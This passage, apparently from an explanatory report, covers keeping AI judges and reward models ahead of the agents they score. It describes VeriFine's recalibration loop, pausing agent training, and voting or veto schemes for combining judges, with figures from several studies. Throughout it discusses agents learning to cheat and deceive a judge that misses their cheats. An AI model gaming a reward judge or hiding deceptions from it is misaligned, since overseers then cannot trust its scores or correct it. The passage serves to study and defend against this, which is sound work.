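When these signals indicate that the judge has become the bottleneck, VeriFine proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the newest model's outputs, good and bad, choosing cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent or where its verdict matters most.
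2. People score these cases, and a software agent tries out revisions to the judge's written criteria.
3. When the revisions stop helping, people examine the remaining disagreements. They may correct the judge or change their own earlier scores.
4. A revision stays only if it improves agreement on the new cases without making agreement on the old ones substantially worse.

A large model, Claude Opus 5, applies the criteria, and a small model learns to imitate its scores. The small model supplies the reward because it is about 300 times faster.

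The first version of the small judge agreed fairly well with people on ordinary scenarios, with a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation was only 0.07 on harder cases collected after the driving model had improved. The second version reached 0.74 on the harder cases. The original test alone would not have revealed the first version's failure, so designers should keep old tests for comparison and add new cases as the agents change.

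The table shows the scores the fixed evaluator gave the driving model. The untrained model scored 60.6. Each row is a separate run that starts from the untrained model and uses the same amount of training.

| Judge in Zhou and colleagues' study | Training examples chosen at random | Training examples chosen using the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
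| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The middle column is the better evidence that the revisions helped, because only the judge changes from row to row. With random examples, the first judge left the driving model slightly worse than it was without training, while the third judge improved it by 8 points.

People scored 612 scenarios across the two calibration batches. Zhou and colleagues also needed expert-checked references and separate annotators to label 732 test cases, and they then froze those labels. The method fails if people can't assess the cases either, or if the fixed evaluator makes the same mistakes as the judge, because both scores would then rise together and G would stay small. People can see from camera images whether a car should brake for a pedestrian, but they can't observe an agent's motives as directly.

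### Pausing the judged agent

Designers can pause the judged agent's training while the judge catches up. Otherwise the agent will keep getting better at whatever the judge misses. They can use the payoff condition to decide when to pause. In the earlier example, a judge that accepts 90% of honest agents stops favouring honesty once it accepts 60% of cheats, so a designer might pause training when it accepts 40% of them.

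This works only if the tests are frequent enough. In Wang's twelve pairings, judges typically lost 30% of their original ability to reject wrong answers within 13 to 49 training steps. A step isn't the same amount of training in Wang's study as in VeriFine, but a test every 150 steps would have come too late in all twelve.

A paused agent also keeps the deceptions it has already learned. Designers can return to a copy saved before the judge's accuracy began to fall, or restart from the original model, as VeriFine does for each new judge, but both options discard some of the agent's training. VeriFine doesn't compare its results with those of a model that kept learning while the judge was revised, so they don't show how much pausing helps.

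Pausing the agent's training doesn't help if the judge can't catch up however long it practises. The judge can also appear to have caught up when it has only memorised the paused agent's cheats and can't catch new ones. Before the agent's training resumes, the judge should have to catch cheats it has never seen.

### Combining judges

Several weak judges may do better than one, depending on how designers combine their verdicts. Suppose three judges each miss 60% of cheats and their mistakes are independent. If the majority decides, the group misses 64.8% of cheats, more than one judge alone. Majority voting reduces misses only when each judge catches more than half of the cheats.

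If any one of three judges can veto an agent, the group misses only 0.6³ = 21.6% of cheats. With the same payoffs as before, a cheat then earns 0.216 × 15 = 3.2 on average and an honest agent earns 0.729 × 10 = 7.3, compared with 9 for both under a single judge. The drawbacks are that the group rejects 27% of honest agents and designers have to run three judges instead of one.

Neither calculation holds if the judges share their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three language models was not reliably better than the best single judge's. On 82 of 83 questions that a specialised decision model answered confidently but wrongly, the median verdict was the same wrong answer.

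Carro and colleagues tested groups of people and panels of language models as judges. Combining people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident votes, produced 45.8% accuracy before a debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. For the language models, increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

Discussion could even make the models less accurate. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss each debate in groups of three. Requiring them to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. When agreement wasn't required, a copy that alone held the true belief changed its answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the false one. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion in panels of seven that mixed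 models from different developers and gave each judge a different persona. Designers who can't assemble such a varied panel would do better to collect each judge's verdict without discussion.
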